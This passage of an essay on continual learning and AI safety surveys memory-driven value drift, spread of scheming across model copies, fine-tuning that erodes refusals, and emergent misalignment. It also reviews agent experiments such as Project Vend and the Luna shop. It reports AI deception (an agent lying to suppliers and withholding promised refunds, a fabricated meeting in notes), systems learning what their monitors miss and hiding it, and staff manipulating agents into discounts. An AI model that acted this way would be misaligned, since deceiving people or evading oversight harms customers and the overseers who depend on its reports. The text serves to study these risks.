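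In Knoche's main example, a developer trains a model to refuse requests that involve deception, as the model understands deception at the time. If the model's understanding of what counts as deception later changes, it may comply with a request it used to refuse, even though its objection to deceiving people hasn't weakened.

Seth Herd, who has studied human amnesia, made this argument about memory in general in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). His analogy is a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child already cared about animals, but the new fact changed what that required. An AI system trained to be helpful and honest towards people might similarly conclude that some AIs count as people, and store that conclusion. Its values would stay the same but apply to different beings. Herd would like to prevent this kind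 of learning, but doubts that developers could separate it neatly from the learning that makes a system useful.

The LessWrong series describes three ways a system's goals might change at work. The first is that jobs reward bad habits. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and negotiators often get better at manipulation. A system that learns from doing a job is in effect being trained again, with success at the job as its goal and nobody selecting the examples for safety. For instance, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

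The second is that a system may think about its goals and revise them. It might notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless, and decide that one matters more. Developers may even encourage this kind of reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its published guidelines for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent might come to see its various values as special cases of a simpler one. Some people have moved from ordinary morality to utilitarianism this way. That change can lead people to take animal suffering seriously, but a system that cared only about ending suffering might decide to end all life. Until recently, a model's thoughts about its goals disappeared when the session ended. If a model can save its conclusions, they may affect all its later behavior.

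It is much less certain that systems would revise their goals this way than that they would pick up habits. A system can think about how to do a task without considering whether it is worth doing. According to the series, though, it will sometimes have to question smaller goals along the way, and this questioning might spread to larger ones.

The third way is for values to spread from one copy to another. At present, copies of a model mostly influence each other through people. Some chatbots have encouraged users to bring out the same persona in other chats and to post prompts that produce it. Copies that shared a memory could influence each other directly. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) that a system could start out aligned, or scheme only occasionally, and become a consistent schemer through updates to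 its memory. He thinks a desire for long-term influence would be especially likely to spread, because a copy that has it has a reason to shape what later copies want. If one copy in a thousand wanted influence and the others didn't, only that copy would have a motive to write persuasive notes to the rest.

How dangerous these changes are depends on two properties of the learning. Updates are *bounded* if they can take a system only a limited distance from the version its developer tested, and *unbounded* otherwise. They are *legible* if people can read what the system has learned, and *inscrutable* if they can't. A short file of notes about Marta's department would be bounded and legible, while a year of nightly changes to the weights might be neither. Both properties come in degrees. A diary of ten thousand pages, for example, would be legible in principle, but probably nobody would read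 it.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers all these risks much worse if updates are unbounded and inscrutable. But it mentions one danger that is greater when a system stores what it learns as text. A system that keeps everything in files could copy itself by copying the files, while copying what a system has learned in its weights requires stealing the weights. Learning would also make it harder for one AI to supervise another, since the supervised system could learn what its supervisor tends to miss.

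### Learning from what works

Steven Byrnes expects a much more drastic change. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he asks how an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could do something as difficult as running an innovative company for years. Random actions would fail, so the AI must have some way to find the right ones. Byrnes sees only two ways that work in practice. The AI could imitate people who can do such things, or it could search for actions that achieve its goals.

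Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitation. Because most of the people they imitate are not ruthless, the models aren't either. A system that learns from consequences has no such restraint. If its training penalises lying, it is penalised only when someone notices the lie, so it learns to avoid getting caught. A reward for making people happy favours drugging them if that works better than helping them. Humans also learn from consequences, but evolution gave them social instincts, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to build an equivalent into a machine.

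Byrnes connects this to continual learning by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. We expect to find new sciences when we open it. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would pile up. Byrnes argues that they would have to judge ideas by whether they worked. After enough centuries, nearly everything in the models would come from what had worked rather than from the people they originally imitated.

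Some researchers who work on language models disagree. A developer could repeat the training that gives a model its character, so that the training's influence never faded. The LessWrong series mentions a daily version, in which a model gets a little character training before it goes back to work. People also interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, which can strengthen those values. For example, an honest office manager who sees a colleague get away with fraud doesn't usually conclude that fraud is a good idea.

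The argument also depends on how much the system learns. Six months of learning Marta's job would add very little to what a system knew from training, and Byrnes himself doubts that language models can learn in the open-ended way he describes. Developers also already use a great deal of reinforcement learning before release. If learning from consequences makes a system ruthless, freezing its weights prevents it from learning more ruthlessness but doesn't remove what it learned before release. Byrnes's argument is therefore a better reason to fear a future kind of AI than to fear a language model that keeps learning about its office.

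### What happens when weights change

Experiments on fine-tuning give the clearest evidence that later training can undo safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though by less. Companies that offer fine-tuning now screen the data customers submit, but screening doesn't help much when the data look harmless.

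In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes declared that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a class. So the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code. A system that learned to take a shortcut on the job might also change in unrelated ways.

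In both experiments, people chose the training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked at models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. In one method, a single model wrote programming problems and then solved them. Nothing in this training was meant to teach bad behaviour, but every model tested became less safe. The researchers also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, measured safety every ten steps, and found a gradual decline. A different agent, which had practised using a computer and concentrated on its own failures, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

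These models were fairly small, and several started from base versions, which have had little safety training to lose. The larger models that companies deploy might be affected less. But the practice was closer to the learning people want from AI systems at work than Qi's harmful examples were, and it still made the models less safe.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay is often cited as an example of what happens when a system learns from strangers, but many of its worst messages repeated what users had told it to say, so it's unclear how much it had learned.

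OpenAI had a more informative failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and approve of their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and that this had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. The company's standard tests had looked fine, although some testers had felt something was slightly off.

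GPT-4o was technically a frozen model. OpenAI had collected the ratings, trained a new version and released it in the usual way. The update shows that training on users' approval can give a model bad habits, and that freezing doesn't help if the tests miss them. But OpenAI could restore the previous version within days because it still existed unchanged. A company whose system changed a little with every conversation could also keep old copies, but it would be harder to tell which one to restore.

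### What happens when only the memory changes

The experiments on memory are a bigger problem for relying on frozen weights as a safeguard. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent whose weights stayed the same throughout. They had it repair ordinary software for three rounds and summarise the strategies that worked, then asked it to write malicious code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the strategies in its context window, but only 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

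They also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory showed that some shortcut had earned good feedback. For example, a medical agent's memory showed that patients had liked reassurance. When a patient said he had been shot, the agent suggested deep breathing. Leading models followed the shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases. Because the researchers wrote these memories by hand, the result shows how easily a bad lesson can mislead a model, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent would learn one.

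*SEABench* (2026), a later benchmark, criticises earlier comparisons of agents before and after learning because they don't show that the learning caused the failures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, partly answer this objection. They gave seven models with fixed weights a memory of harmless tasks, such as finding things on websites, and then tested them with harmful requests:

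| Model | Harmful browser requests carried out, before (%) | After (%) | Harmful household requests carried out, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 77.0 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

The browser test has only 100 requests, so Claude's rise on it could be chance. But all seven models got worse on all three of Zhao and colleagues' tests, which is very unlikely to be chance.

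To check whether longer prompts were to blame, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In this test, GPT-4o carried out 51 per cent of the harmful browser requests with its memories and 38 per cent with the extra instructions, close to its original 37 per cent. The content of the memories therefore seems to have caused the increase. They were records of completed tasks, and they made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

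Memory can also cause harm without making a system any more willing to cause it. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested AI assistants in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar's office and a real set of emails from the energy company Enron. They couldn't simply count mistakes over time, because Enron's emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse, and an assistant with no memory also made more mistakes. So they stopped the clock at intervals and gave the assistant the same test requests each time, with a longer and longer history in its memory:

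q(ℓ) = average of U(x, ℓ) over all test requests x

Here ℓ is the number of past interactions in memory. U is 1 if something in its memory led the assistant to answer unsafely and the same model without memory answered safely, and 0 otherwise. In the simulated offices, q rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for memory systems that searched their whole history, and stayed around 0.1 to 0.2 for one that kept only recent exchanges. These figures do not measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a trial run.

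Most of the unsafe answers were mistakes an overworked clerk might make. In one case, a system read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarised this as a range for European staff and later promised a third employee £20,000. Other agents in the tests could use a developer's computer. After reading more records of routine work, these agents more often followed their own earlier notes in ways that exposed passwords, and none noticed the problem.

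The content of the notes probably matters more than their number. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with biased memories, neutral memories or no memories. Biased memories made every model considerably worse at using its tools, even when they were a small fraction of what the agent retrieved, while neutral memories did little harm. Together, these studies show that memory can make a frozen system less careful and easier to mislead. None shows a system acquiring a lasting goal of its own, which is what Mallen and Byrnes worry about.

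### How much of the safeguard is left

One reply is that companies have already given up much of the protection of frozen weights by adding memory, which is useful and leaves the weights unchanged. An agent with memory can change its behaviour after release, as Zhao and colleagues' agents did, and testing the model without its memories won't reveal the change. If the office assistant saves a note after the professor talks it out of the spending rules, the effect may be permanent.

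But a note can be much easier to remove than a change to the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that someone can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. Marta could find the professor's note, delete it, and have her old assistant back. So freezing the weights still gives people a known version to return to, which is a weaker protection than having a system that can't change. It also works only if someone finds the right note. In the severance case, each original email was accurate, and the mistake arose when the system combined them.

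Others reply that frozen models are already dangerous enough. Qwen3-8B carried out 65 per cent of the harmful browser requests before it had any memories, and the AI agents that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests, when a model's weights normally stay fixed. These cases show that freezing the weights isn't sufficient for safety, but not that learning would make no difference.

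A system that keeps readable notes might even be easier to oversee than one that never learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that people could read the notes to see what a system knows, and correct a mistake as soon as it appeared instead of waiting for the next version. One reader added that what a system chooses to remember might be a more reliable sign of its values than what it tells people. There is some evidence that checking memories can work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checked the memories an assistant had retrieved and predicted whether they would lead to an unsafe answer before the assistant gave it. The monitor caught 97 per cent of these cases in the medical practice and 98 per cent in the registrar's office, but raised many false alarms. It would be much less useful against a system that knew people were reading its notes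 and wrote them accordingly.

Vladimir Nesov forecasts that early continual learning will put many people out of work before it makes AI much more dangerous. He sees a possible benefit in this, because politicians might start paying attention to AI, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, while there is still time to act, though he doesn't claim to know what they would do.

A reader doubted that the public would see chatbots learning from their users as different from any other progress in AI. He knew a university professor who, in February 2024, offered students extra credit for asking ChatGPT who the leading expert in his field was and correcting it if it named anyone else. The professor believed his students were teaching the model. People who already think chatbots learn from them may not be especially alarmed when chatbots start doing so.

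## What long-running agent experiments show about learning from experience

An agent that runs the same shop for months has far more chances to learn from people than a chatbot does. Since 2025, AI companies, start-ups and hobbyists have had agents run vending machines, a shop and a café, and play video games, for weeks or months at a time. These agents relied on notes rather than changes to their weights, so they are the closest real examples of an AI assistant at Marta's desk.

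An agent learns from experience when it does better later because of what happened to it earlier. Its results alone don't show whether it learned. A shop run by an agent can start making money because its owners installed a better model, and it can lose money for reasons no manager could learn to fix, such as a bad location.

### A correction that lasted a few days

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for paying. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, wrote to wholesalers and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. The full history of the business was too long for its context window, so it had a tool for keeping notes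 on things like cash flow.

Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

These results are dated, because Anthropic has replaced Sonnet 3.7 many times since, but one episode is still a good test of learning. Claudius was giving Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

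Claudius did respond to some suggestions, such as when it announced a "Custom Concierge" service after an employee proposed taking pre-orders for unusual items. But it could act on that suggestion at once, whereas it had to stick to its decision about discounts every time a new customer asked for one.

At least three failures could have undone that decision. Claudius may never have noticed the lesson, since language models tend to agree with what people tell them, and "excellent point" may have been only politeness. It may have understood the lesson but not stored it, so that the decision was lost once the conversation left the context window. Or it may have stored the decision but not used it, either because it didn't check its notes or because it checked them and still gave the discount when someone asked politely.

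These three failures need different remedies, though from outside each looks like an agent that can't learn. An agent that misses lessons needs better judgement, which more space for notes won't provide. One that notices lessons but doesn't store them needs better tools or habits for taking notes, or possibly changes to its weights if the lesson is hard to put into words. One that stores lessons but doesn't use them needs better retrieval or a longer context window. Changing the weights might also help, because the agent would no longer have to look the lesson up.

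Anthropic wrote that learning and memory were substantial challenges. It also blamed poor tools, and suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it much too willing to grant requests. These explanations are all plausible, but without the notes Claudius made that week, nobody outside the project can tell which failure caused the discounts to return.

### The employee who was late 17 times

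A later shop, Andon Market, left a better record. It opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026, selling books, candles, prints and games, with an agent called Luna as its manager. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna picked the stock, commissioned a mural, set the opening hours and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' shops and cafés as multi-agent systems, in which a lead agent acts as chief executive and others handle jobs such as procurement.

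On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan says Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs says Claude Opus 4.8 in a tweet that appears in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. How long Luna took to act is more relevant to learning than the fact that a machine fired a person, which most headlines focused on.

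Luna had stored the rule. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired the person. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days meant a formal warning, and further lateness meant dismissal.

Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one occasion, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna may well have detected each late arrival but missed the pattern. Patterns across months are harder to spot than single incidents for an agent that works from whatever is in its context window that day.

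But missed cases can't fully explain the delay. The handbook required three cases for a formal warning, and six were recorded, which was enough unless they were spread far apart. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it did nothing that affected the person's contract. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, this was partly because the handbook was no longer in its working memory.

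Staff at Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own policies, and it found them. Luna had already stored the rule and could retrieve it, but nothing had prompted it to look, so this was mainly a failure to use a stored lesson.

Finding the rule didn't decide the outcome, either. According to Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal*, Luna first recommended a formal warning. It moved to dismissal only after a human manager described earlier offline conversations about the employee's performance and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna had taken no part in those conversations, so it could not have noticed, stored or used them on its own. A human manager in the same job would probably have heard about them informally.

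Three things therefore went wrong with a single lesson about one employee. Luna did not notice the pattern of lateness, did not consult a rule it had written, and never received some of the evidence. If Andon Labs had reported only that the agent "forgot", more memory would have seemed the obvious remedy, but it would have solved only part of the problem.

Luna could manage the first two steps, noticing a lesson and storing it, without help when the lesson was obvious. Claw Times, relaying NBC News, reports that Luna saw a security camera still of an employee using a phone during a slow hour and added a stricter phone rule to the handbook. As the late employee's case showed, though, Luna did not always enforce the rules in that handbook.

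The dismissal also gave Luna a chance to learn, since it had now found, read and acted on its attendance policy. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a later incident, in July, when Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee wrote to say they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the episode as "no issue".

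This is about as close as the record of Andon Market comes to a test of learning from experience, and Luna seems to have failed it. The test is weak, because one late morning doesn't break a rule about three late mornings, and many human managers would have let it go. But a manager who had just dismissed somebody for lateness would probably have noted that the shop opened an hour and a half late.

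According to TechFeed's summary, Andon Labs believes that current agents follow direct instructions but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting without a prompt. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that the company also names poor memory as one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, and that Luna once forgot to arrange staff for the shop's opening. Acting without a prompt is a largely separate problem from memory, since an agent with perfect recall could still wait to be asked. One of Luna's staff seems to have experienced something like this. He told Pirate Wires, in *the first human fired by ai* (2026), that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

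Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading models and says that most would have decided as Luna did. This is useful evidence of the models' judgement when they are asked to decide, but Luna's trouble came in the earlier months, when nobody had asked it to.

What an agent writes about its own learning is weak evidence that it has learned. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its name, Luna, an AI agent that runs a shop, reports having learned that humans are much better with customers in person than it had expected. A model can write that on its first day. To show learning, Luna would have to run the shop differently afterwards, for instance by giving its staff more say over what happens at the counter.

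### What the operators learned

The most impressive improvement in any of these experiments came between the first and second phases of Project Vend. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and that money-losing weeks largely disappeared. By December 2025 it had machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed much besides the model. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and a way to set itself reminders. Its inventory system now always displayed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before answering a request for it, instead of naming a low price on the spot. Anthropic described this as rediscovering bureaucracy, because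 checklists give an organisation a kind of institutional memory.

People did most of the remembering, however. They noticed that Claudius was selling things at a loss, worked out why, and made sure it saw the purchase price every time, so it didn't need to remember its past failure to check. This was a good fix for lessons that Claudius stored but didn't use. It also supports Zvi Mowshowitz's view that AI tools would do much better if people put more effort into teaching them.

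It is less encouraging for a system that has to teach itself. Luna's handbook shows that agents can write procedures, but Luna had nobody to build the handbook into the software so that it came up whenever an employee arrived late. An agent seeking power against people's wishes would also have nobody to do this for it.

Anthropic also tried giving Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as the hundred or more it turned down. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which used up much of the money saved. Anthropic concluded that Seymour might have been a hindrance. Seymour had no more experience of customers than Claudius, and Anthropic noted that it also ran on the same underlying model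 and had many of the same blind spots.

The customers also changed. Anthropic's employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which must account for some of the improvement, and they found other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Another employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for the name he wanted for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a man called Mihir had been elected to the job.

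Reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated the machine into giving away its entire stock when Anthropic handed it to them, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic had already used months of lessons from its own staff to improve the agent's tools and prompts, but these improvements did not protect it from people who tried new tactics. In a struggle for power, opponents would behave more like the reporters than like ordinary customers.

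If Anthropic is right that the trouble lay largely in training for helpfulness, these shops may understate how much notes can help an agent. An agent less inclined to please people might have kept to its decision about discounts with the same memory. By contrast, Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* mentions an agent in Andon Labs' simulated vending business that promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Such an agent would be harder to exploit, though not necessarily better at learning.

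### When the context window fills up

That simulation, Vending-Bench, is the best evidence on whether long runs go wrong because agents run out of memory. Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, introduced it in February 2025. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. It can use only a limited stretch of recent history at a time, but it can save information in a notepad and two searchable stores.

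The results from 2025 varied widely from run to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, but one run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In one episode, the model acted as though a delivery had arrived before it had, could not restock the machine, decided that the business had failed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

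Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when an agent's context window filled, and the earliest events began to drop out, and when its run collapsed. This suggests that forgetting did not cause the failures. Agents misread delivery schedules, lost track of orders or got caught in loops, and then rarely recovered. The agent that wrote to the FBI needed to notice that it had been wrong about the delivery, which has little to do with how much it could store.

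The finding applies to sudden collapses in older models. Looking for the day sales stopped would miss a slow failure like Luna's, in which a shop keeps running, but badly, while nobody enforces the handbook.

Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. It lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to cheat, and scores the agent on its final bank balance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 at launch, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000.

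This progress came from new models. Each run starts with no notes from earlier runs, so Gemini couldn't use what it learned about dishonest suppliers in one run in the next. An agent could still learn within a run, for example by working out in March which supplier cheats and avoiding that supplier until December. The final balance doesn't show whether it did, because an agent that negotiates well but forgets what it learned about suppliers could still finish with more money than one that remembers but negotiates badly.

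### Notes that mislead

Notes can do harm if an agent writes down something false and later trusts it. During the first phase of Project Vend, the agent Claudius claimed for a time to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders himself. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that somebody had modified it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. The false note may have helped, because Claudius went back to normal after giving this explanation, but Claudius couldn't tell the note from a true one.

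Video games make such errors easier to study because anyone can check the notes against the game. In February 2025, Anthropic began broadcasting Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing Pokémon Red, a game that children finish in a few dozen hours. The model kept notes it could edit, and when its context filled up, it wrote a summary and continued from there. In Anthropic's tests, it beat three of the game's eight gym leaders, while an older Claude model failed to leave the house where the game begins.

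The notes let the model keep the same plan over thousands of moves, but errors in them also misled it. David Hershey, who built the set-up at Anthropic, described how the model would record the wrong location for the way out of a forest and then spend hours searching a small area around it. The model stored and used the note successfully, but it did not treat repeated failures as evidence that the note was wrong. It might have got out sooner without the note.

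Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, using software by Joel Zhang, an independent engineer, that provided helper agents for difficult routes and information taken directly from the game. Google's technical report on the model described a problem with the agent's notes, which it called "context poisoning". Once a false belief got into the agent's goals or summaries, it could take a very long time to remove. At several points, Gemini became convinced that it needed an item called Tea to get past a guard, and it spent many hours looking for it. The item exists only in a later remake of the game. The false belief came from general knowledge acquired in training, and it persisted because it was in the notes.

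Gemini's first complete run took about 813 hours and its second about 406. Zhang probably did most of the learning behind this improvement, because he kept adjusting his software during the first run and held it fixed for the second.

False memories can also spread through a group. The AI Village, which the non-profit AI Digest started in April 2025, gives several agents from different companies a computer each, a shared chat and a goal that lasts for days or weeks. The first four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in a month. Each kept its own written memory from day to day, and they also had shared documents and email accounts, so they could resume unfinished projects.

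In the summer of 2025, the agents organised an event in a San Francisco park, and about two dozen people came. During the preparations, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people, and the agents spent hours looking for it. Marta would have asked who had seen the list last. Each agent instead had a message from a colleague and perhaps a note of its own, both of which made the list seem real. AI Digest found that models released later in the year invented things and got stuck less often, so this improvement again came with new models.

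### Who did the learning

Put side by side, the cases in which a later result might reflect earlier experience mostly have a simpler explanation:

| Comparison | What happened | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase to second | Losing weeks largely disappeared | Model, tools, procedures and the customers' behaviour |
| Vending-Bench 2, Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Opus 4.6 | Average balance rose from about $5,500 to $8,000 | Model; no notes carried over |
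| Gemini's two runs of Pokémon Blue | Time fell from about 813 hours to 406 | The engineer's software |
| Luna before and after the dismissal | Still excused a very late opening | Model |

New models and human engineering account for nearly all of the documented improvement. The agents' own experience clearly helped them within a task, since Gemini could not have finished a game lasting hundreds of hours without some record of where it had been. But there is very little evidence that experience made the agents more skilled, which is different from helping them remember things like which badges they had won.

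None of these experiments set out to measure whether agents with notes improve at a job, so they aren't evidence that such agents can't. Anthropic acknowledges that there was no clean break between the two phases of Project Vend and that it kept changing the design throughout. Luna's model changed at least once within a few months. Owners who want a shop to succeed will install the best model they can get, but then they can't find out what the old one would have learned.

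To test properly whether an agent learns from experience, Andon Labs could run two copies of the same agent in two similar shops for six months, without changing the model or the instructions, and erase one copy's notes every week. If the copy that kept its notes did steadily better, its experience would be the most likely cause. Researchers could more easily repeat the same test requests as an agent's memory grew, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did for safety failures, and measure whether its pricing or hiring improved. Controlled benchmarks of learning do something similar with much shorter tasks.

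Profit is a poor substitute for such a test. Andon Market's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV. Its rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months. If the rent came out of that balance, the shop's sales covered nearly all its other costs, and the loss may be largely due to high rent rather than bad management.

The same goes for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, has been the manager since 18 April 2026. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) explains that Mona wakes about every half hour to answer messages and make decisions. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered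 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs on these orders and on the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's stranger purchases to customers.

By the spring, the AI-run café in Stockholm had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, though Republic World notes that much of the money had gone on one-time costs. In November the café was still losing money. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reports that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

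The café was still unprofitable after Mona had run it for nearly seven months, which is no sign of rapid learning. But the café was also hard to find, Business Today reported in April. One visitor walked past the entrance twice and later emailed Mona about it. A human manager might have put up a bigger sign that week, or might have gone bankrupt by August, as new cafés often do. Nobody ran a second café on the same street with a human manager, so we can't tell how much better a human would have done.

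Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed Luna's late employee much sooner. He is very likely right, but this is his judgement, not a measurement. Vending-Bench had a human baseline in 2025. One person who had never seen the game played for about five hours and finished with $844, well under half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average. This gives some idea of how a beginner compares with a model that has read a great deal about retail, but it doesn't show how the same person would have done on a fifth attempt, after four simulated years of mistakes.

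## Whether lasting learning has to reach the weights

Andon Labs' agents kept what they learned in notes, so their problems don't show whether changing the weights would have worked better. In 2026, several groups tested this more directly by giving a model a series of related tasks and varying where it could store its experience. If a context window or notes work as well as new weights, a frozen model can learn on the job, but if they don't, freezing the weights limits what an AI system can learn there.

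### Three places for the same lesson

Context, notes and weights each have drawbacks as places to keep a lesson. An AI assistant can immediately use whatever is in its context window, but it uses computing power to process everything there, relevant or not. Keeping a note takes almost no resources, but a note about budget requests may not come up when somebody asks about ordering chairs, even if it applies. The assistant can use a lesson stored in its weights without looking it up, but changing the weights takes time and computing power, and may damage something else it knew.

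People want an assistant to remember a preference tomorrow, follow a new policy next week, and keep the abilities that its testers checked last month. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue that changing the weights is not the right way to meet all of these demands. They consider the weights a poor place to store a supplier's return policy, for example, because the policy changes often and someone may need to check the source of an answer.

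### Why new training damages old skills

Adding a new note leaves the old notes unchanged, but training a network on a new task can damage its old skills, because the same weights contribute to many skills. Training adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the model's error on the current examples, and the old examples play no part in the calculation. If a weight matters for both purchase requests and bookkeeping, training on purchase requests can move it to a value that makes the model worse at bookkeeping.

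Researchers usually measure the damage as backward transfer, the average change in a model's performance on earlier tasks after it has learned later ones:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i), summed from i = 1 to T − 1

T is the number of tasks, which the model learns one after another. R_i,i is its accuracy on task i just after learning it, and R_T,i is its accuracy on task i after learning all T tasks. A negative result means the model has forgotten something.

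Suppose the assistant learns bookkeeping, then room bookings, then grant applications. Its accuracy at bookkeeping falls from 80 per cent just after learning it to 60 per cent at the end, and its accuracy at room bookings falls from 70 to 66 per cent. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average of these two changes, −20 and −4, or −12 percentage points. It leaves out grant applications because the assistant learned no task after them.

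A system that never learns anything has a backward transfer (BWT) of zero, the same score as a system that learns new tasks and forgets nothing. Researchers therefore also measure forward transfer, how much earlier tasks help with later ones.

The classic remedy for forgetting is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a penalty for moving the weights that mattered to earlier tasks. While the model learns something new, training minimises

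L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the error on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value after the old task. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the model's answers on the old task depend on weight i. λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

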